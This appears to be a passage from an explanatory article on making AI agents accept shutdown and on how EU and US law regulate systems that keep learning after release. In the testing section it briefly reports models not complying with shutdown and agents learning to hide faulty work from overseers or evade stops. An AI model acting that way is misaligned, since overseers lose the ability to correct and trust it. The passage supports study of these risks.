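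In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds. The agent plays a series of rounds without remembering earlier ones, and its reward shrinks each time it repeats a running time within the series. Suppose the reward is 1 for a well-played round and shrinks by 10% with each repetition. Over four rounds, an agent that always chooses the long running time gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44. An agent that picks long or short at random gets 3.71 on average, so training favours random choice. The agents learned to choose between running times more or less at random and to collect rewards effectively within each one.

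Further learning could easily undo this. If an owner later retrained the agent with a reward for each task it completed, longer runs would earn more reward, and the agent could come to prefer staying on. To prevent that, every later update would also have to use the special reward.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps numerical payoffs but divides them into five parts in a strict order. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, avoiding large side effects and, last, the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a breach higher in the order. Under utility indifference, the construction machine had no reason to write the stop routine. It would have one here because keeping the switch available is a separate part, ranked second.

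Soares and colleagues had anticipated a difficulty with such rankings. A machine that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. If a working switch counts for 1,000 and the whole task for 1, raising the chance that the switch works by 0.2 percentage points counts for 2, which is more than finishing the task. Large weights can therefore make a machine safe but fairly useless, unless someone also limits how much checking it may do.

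Nayebi proves that if each part is learned with only a small error, and the agent plans almost perfectly, the probability of a safety violation stays below a calculable limit, even over many steps and when the agent creates copies of itself. But the limit depends on the size of the errors, so an owner who retrains the agent has to measure them again. Nayebi also proves that once an attacker can modify the agent freely, no general method can determine whether it will ever stop being corrigible, though checks over a fixed period remain possible.

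*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests that these ideas should be combined. ("Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, as in a strict ranking.) It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person, and proposes that shutdown should work like an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. A machine that accepted being stopped while sorting boxes would then have at least as much reason to accept it during important work.

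The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving machines something like a mother's care for people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studies how a machine could acquire such care from another system, and mainly whether the care would survive further learning. It gives mathematical conditions under which a learned judgement about which actions are acceptable survives later training, even if that training changes how the network internally represents the world. These results apply to a finite world, which real users do not live in. Even with these results, the paper keeps the off switch outside the part of the machine that learns to care.

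### Testing and rules for current models

In tests, current AI models have not always complied with shutdown. The theorems don't establish how a particular company's agent will behave, so its owner has to test it. The number of interruptions can be misleading. If staff stopped an agent 40 times in March and only 10 times in June, the agent may have improved, or it may have learned to do its questionable work where nobody looks. The owner can tell which by checking 500 randomly chosen tasks each month. If 8% of them contain a serious fault in both months, the agent has learned to avoid being stopped without getting better at its job. The owner should also repeat the shutdown tests after every update, since an agent that complied in March may have learned a workaround by June.

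Developers have begun to write acceptance of shutdown into the rules for their models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for six weeks of public comment. The code would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code to train its models after the consultation. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is meant to guide development from 2027.

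The draft also says that a model should count any breach of the code as a failure. This could matter more than the ban on resistance, because it affects what the model learns. If an agent evades a stop and finishes its task, and the training program scores the result as a success, the agent learns to evade the next stop. Scoring the result as a failure prevents this, but only if the scorer detects the evasion. If the scorer misses most evasions, training will still reward the agents that hide them best.

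## What the law requires of systems that learn in use

The EU AI Act binds any company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, unlike Microsoft's code of conduct, which Microsoft can rewrite whenever it likes. The Act became law in 2024, but an amending law postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

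The Act divides most duties between the *provider*, who develops a system, and the *deployer*, who uses it. The lender built the credit model it uses, so it is both. A lender that bought its model would be only a deployer, unless it changed the model so much that the law treated it as the new provider.

### The 2020 draft and the AI Act compared

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the Act as it now stands. The Omnibus did not alter the wording on stop controls, feedback loops, corrective action or planned changes.

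| Subject | Parliament's draft, 2020 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | Not mentioned in the articles | Mentioned in Articles 3, 15 and 43 |
| Oversight | "Full", and "at any time" | Effective, and in proportion to the risk (Article 14) |
| Stopping | People can alter or halt the system | A stop button or similar, leading to a safe state (Article 14) |
| Fallback | Required | Optional (Article 15) |
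| Disabling | Must be possible for a single function | One of several remedies for a system that breaks the rules (Article 20) |
| Reverting | Must be possible | Not mentioned |

Article 3 defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means a system can count as AI whether or not it learns in use, so the lender could not avoid the Act by freezing its model.

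Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override a decision and to interrupt the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The safe-state requirement improves on the 2020 draft, which treated halting as safe in itself. But the Act doesn't require a separate switch for the learning. The lender could comply with a single button that stops all lending decisions, even if the Sunday program kept retraining the model.

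Article 15 has the only requirement written specifically for systems that keep learning. Their developers must remove or minimise the risk that biased results from the system will shape the data it learns from later. The lender faces this risk because its model learns only from people it approved. Lending to a small random sample of rejected applicants would be one way to comply. Under the same article, robustness "may" be achieved through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Parliament wanted to make this fallback compulsory, but the final text leaves it optional.

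### What survived of the duty to disable and revert

Parliament's draft required only that it be possible to disable a function, but Article 20 of the Act requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Under Article 26, deployers with reason to think that normal use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

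The Act's triggers are also better than those in the 2020 draft, which may not have covered a model that marks down loan applicants from certain postcodes. Under Article 26, the lender would probably have to stop using such a model, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right. The provider must also report any breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, because the Act defines it as a "serious incident".

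The Act leaves out two parts of Parliament's demand. It applies its remedies to the whole system, not to one function, and it never requires a return to an earlier version. In week 14 the lender could lawfully correct the model by restoring the week 8 weights, but it could also repair the current version or take it out of use. This flexibility is sensible when the earlier version has the same fault.

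However, the Act doesn't require the lender to prepare for a rollback. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but the Act does not list saved weights among the records they must keep. A lender that overwrites its model every Sunday could therefore meet the record-keeping rules and still be unable to restore an earlier version.

The Act relies on monitoring to catch faults that develop after release. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and reviewing information about how their systems perform in use. Recital 155 describes this monitoring as "key" to dealing in time with risks from systems that continue to learn. The lender's approval-gap monitor would fit naturally into such a plan.

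The July 2026 amendment makes that monitor easier to run lawfully. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Its strict conditions include that the lender must show it could not detect and correct the bias with other data, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

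### Which weekly retrainings need a new assessment?

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" makes a new assessment necessary. Under Article 3, a change made after release is substantial if

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and
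- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Article 43(4) applies this to systems that keep learning. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The instructions for use must also list these changes, so a deployer's overseer can find out what the system may learn to do.

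Suppose the lender's first assessment includes a plan to retrain the model every week by the same method, on the same kinds of data. Under the plan, the lender will test each new version on saved applications before release and reject any with accuracy below 88% or an approval gap above 5 percentage points.

| Change | Covered by the plan? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Week 5: usual retraining, accuracy 90%, gap 4.2 points | Yes | No |
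| Week 9: usual retraining, gap 6.1 points | No | Yes, and this version should fail it |
| Week 10: a security fix that changes no scores | No | Probably not |
| Week 12: phone bills added as a new input | No | Yes, if they affect accuracy or fairness |
| Week 20: scores used to screen job applicants | No | Yes, because the purpose has changed |

A new assessment would not make the week 9 version acceptable, so in practice the lender has to reject it and keep the week 8 model. If the lender released the week 9 version by mistake, it would have a duty to correct or disable that version. The exception for planned changes doesn't remove that duty, even if a harmful version stays within every limit in the plan.

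Without a plan, any of the 52 retrainings in a year could need its own assessment, depending on what "affected" means. Read literally, the word covers a small improvement in accuracy as well as a loss. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, suggests asking whether a change *significantly* affects performance, bias or robustness. (Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or advised on the series, though the author is responsible for the views in it.)

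One of CERRE's examples closely resembles the lender's case. A company retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications, and the results shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE does not classify this change as either substantial or routine, and asks for official guidance with worked examples of each.

A new assessment may take less work than it sounds. CERRE points to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on anything the modification doesn't affect. If the lender adds phone bills, it would have to retest accuracy and fairness, but probably not the stop button.

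#### Who sets the limits

The exception gives providers a reason to write broad plans. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because a broader assessment covers more later changes. If the lender had set its limit at 15 points instead of 5, the week 9 version would pass.

For credit models, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Article 43(2) requires no outside body for most of the listed uses, so nobody independent has to approve the limit before the model goes into use. An authority can challenge it later, but by then the model may have refused many people credit. This is probably the weakest point in the Act's treatment of learning systems. The Commission can require outside assessment for these uses, and it would do well to start with systems that retrain themselves.

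The wording of a limit matters as much as its size. A fixed minimum accuracy of 88% would prevent bio-creep, the gradual decline that comes from accepting many small losses, but a limit of "no more than 1 point less accurate than last week" would allow it. A plan that only announces weekly retraining should not qualify for the exception either, because it determines nothing about the model's performance.

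#### When one system's update affects another

CERRE also describes a hospital that connects four AI systems from different makers. System A estimates the risk of an operation, and System C uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm about a patient after the operation. The maker of System A retrains it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But System C, which hasn't been changed, has only been tested with the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse.

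Each system may still comply with the Act on its own. The definition of a substantial modification compares a system with its first assessment, so it does not clearly cover a risk that arises between systems. The monitoring required by Article 72 could reveal the problem, but only if someone at the hospital examines the four systems together.

### Late guidance and old systems

Companies still lack much of the guidance they need to apply these rules. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission issued draft guidelines in May 2026, more than three months late. These cover only which systems count as high-risk, and guidance on what providers and deployers must do is to follow. In June, CERRE reported that the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines for substantial modifications.

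Technical standards are late as well, and lawmakers gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the lender has to work out for itself what "effective" oversight of a weekly update means.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
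| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, including credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |

The Commission's deadline leaves only three months between its guidance on monitoring and the start of the rules for credit models.

The postponement also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already in use before the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the lender puts its model into service in January 2027 and retrains it every Sunday, all of the original weights may have changed by 2030. The lender could still argue that the design has never changed, because it was always "a model that retrains weekly".

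Retraining that significantly affects the model's behaviour is better read as a significant change. The opposing argument has some basis, since a design is more than one set of weights, but accepting it would exempt a system from the high-risk rules even though nothing it had learned since January 2027 had been assessed. The text is unclear on this point, so the Commission should clarify it in its guidelines.

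### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, has stricter rules about learning than the AI Act. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive. Its most demanding rules cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

Suppose a factory robot uses a camera to detect people and slows down when someone comes near. If the detector keeps learning in the factory, it is a self-evolving safety component. According to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, the manufacturer cannot assess such a component alone, and an independent body has to do it. This requirement would not apply if the robot learned only how to stack boxes faster and a fixed system kept people safe.

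Annex III of the regulation adds rules for control systems that evolve and act with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, whatever it learns.
- Software that performs a safety function must allow the recording of data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.
- It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

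The first rule works like the outer limit in a Simplex system, because an engineer can check a robot's permitted space without understanding what the robot has learned. The last rule is the closest equivalent in current EU law to Parliament's disabling clause. It goes further than the AI Act by requiring that correction always be possible, but it doesn't specify how. Depending on the fault, stopping the learning, restoring an earlier version or retraining the detector could be enough.

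#### Does a fixed model evolve?

Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stopped learning before sale. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, by the testing company Intertek, argues that it can. On this view, the term depends on a system's capability, so a model with fixed weights may be self-evolving if it learned in training to respond flexibly to new inputs.

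There is a reasonable safety argument for this reading. A neural network that detects people can fail in ways that nobody predicted and endanger workers, even if its weights were fixed in the factory. An independent check would therefore be useful whether or not the network is still learning.

Intertek's reading is, however, a weak interpretation of the words. A fixed model gives different answers to different inputs, but so does a thermostat, and few people would say that a thermostat evolves. If the detector responds to the same picture in the same way in January and June, it hasn't evolved in any ordinary sense. Intertek's reading would also bring many ordinary machine-learning components under rules for systems that change themselves. Intertek sells the assessments that manufacturers would then need, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make its reading wrong.

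Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, a manufacturer with a fixed detector can either pay for an assessment it may not need, or sell the machine without one and risk an authority taking Intertek's view. A short official definition, based on whether a system's behaviour changes after release, would remove most of the doubt.

#### The 2026 amendment

Machinery with AI was originally going to fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The July 2026 amendment removed it from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should therefore not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

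Those additions have to reflect the AI Act's rules on oversight, robustness, logging and monitoring. The Machinery Regulation already contained provisions on self-evolving behaviour, which can apply before the additions are made. A robot with a learning safety system will therefore be subject to specific rules from January 2027, more than ten months before the lender's credit model.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

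The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency normally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally have to apply again before making a significant change. This process suits devices with a fixed design, such as hip implants, better than software that improves with new data.

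In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, and Congress gave it a basis in law in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews both together. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, a plan should have three parts:

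- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose a program looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each new version finds at least 90% of cases in test images from hospitals that supplied no training data. If a new version finds 92% and passes the other tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. If it finds 88%, the manufacturer must not release it under the plan. Teaching the program to find broken ribs would probably need a new application, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

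If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. The agency also recommends telling users that the device has a plan and what each update changed, which would help overseers whose experience is out of date.

Another rule limits bio-creep from one product to the next. Many new devices reach the US market because they are similar enough to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new one with the version the FDA originally authorised. A modified version can be used for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

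The main difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's pass marks before anyone relies on them, whereas under the AI Act the lender writes its own and assesses itself. The lender's plan would be much more convincing if it had to go through a similar review.

#### Few plans, and perhaps no continuous learners

Manufacturers have been slow to use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan.

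The researchers also checked each plan for four elements: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They found all four for 72% of the plans. They call the low numbers a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet. Some manufacturers may have no significant changes to make, so a plan would be wasted effort.

It is less clear whether any authorised device learns continuously. The FDA's guidance allows continuous learning in principle, because it covers automatic changes as well as changes that people review. When the agency first proposed the plans in 2019, the AI devices it had authorised were typically locked. Eglovitch's figures do not separate automatic updates from manual ones, so the 43 plans don't show that any device now retrains itself on patient data. If a plan requires a human decision before each release,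 the system is still locked, though its maker can replace it more quickly.

### Learning in flight

Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to aircraft, and Article 14, which includes the stop control, is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The July 2026 amendment extended this duty to further parts of aviation law.

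Aviation authorities have started with systems that do not learn in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them and excludes those that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap, published the same year, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes while it operates. It treats the two separately because evidence about a fixed system does not apply to one that keeps changing.

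An airline can still benefit from experience under this approach. Its aircraft can record data in flight, and the manufacturer can use the data to train a new version on the ground and submit it for approval. But the aircraft can't adapt within seconds, which was the purpose of the neural network in NASA's F-15. An airliner might one day carry a similar network, but its maker would first have to convince the authorities that the monitor and the fallback work without engineers supervising from a control room.

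Waiting seems right for passenger aircraft. A modern airliner already flies very safely without learning in the air, so the possible benefit is small compared with the damage a learned fault could do.

### Who pays for a learned defect?

When approval rules fail to prevent harm, an injured person may have to show what was wrong with a product that has changed since she bought it.

Suppose a device that adjusts insulin doses learns from its user. It works well in January, but by June it has learned to give too much insulin, and the user ends up in hospital. The manufacturer runs a saved copy of the January version on her June readings, and it recommends the correct dose.

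Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, the injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Even then, the manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. A saved copy of the system as supplied is strong evidence of that if the copy works properly.

Her best reply would be that the defect did exist in January, because the fault was the design that allowed the device to learn dangerous doses, not the June dose itself. This describes what went wrong better, but it is much harder to prove. She would need to know how the device learns, what data it used and whether a reasonable limit would have prevented the overdose, and the manufacturer holds nearly all of that information.

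A new directive, adopted in 2024, deals with most of this problem. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to continue learning after sale. If the defect comes from software still under the manufacturer's control, including updates, the manufacturer can no longer defend itself by showing that the product worked correctly when it was sold.

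The new directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one. The manufacturer can try to disprove it. Saved versions may now help the patient as much as the manufacturer, because comparing them can show when the dose began to rise.

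Manufacturers and hospitals could still dispute who had control. Suppose a hospital switches off the manufacturer's dose limits and retrains the device on its own patients' data. The manufacturer will argue that any defect arose outside its control, and the law may treat the hospital as the maker of a modified product. The manufacturer's argument is much weaker if it designed the device to learn from each hospital's data.

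None of this helps the people whom the lender's model refused, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or financial loss alone. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to prove other harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

A refused applicant would have to rely mainly on anti-discrimination law. Under that law, the lender must justify itself once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but she cannot see a 12-point gap in approval rates from a single refusal letter. The best evidence is in the lender's logs, which show who applied in weeks 9 to 14 and which version of the model refused them. If the lender keeps these logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months, they may be gone before she learns she has a case.
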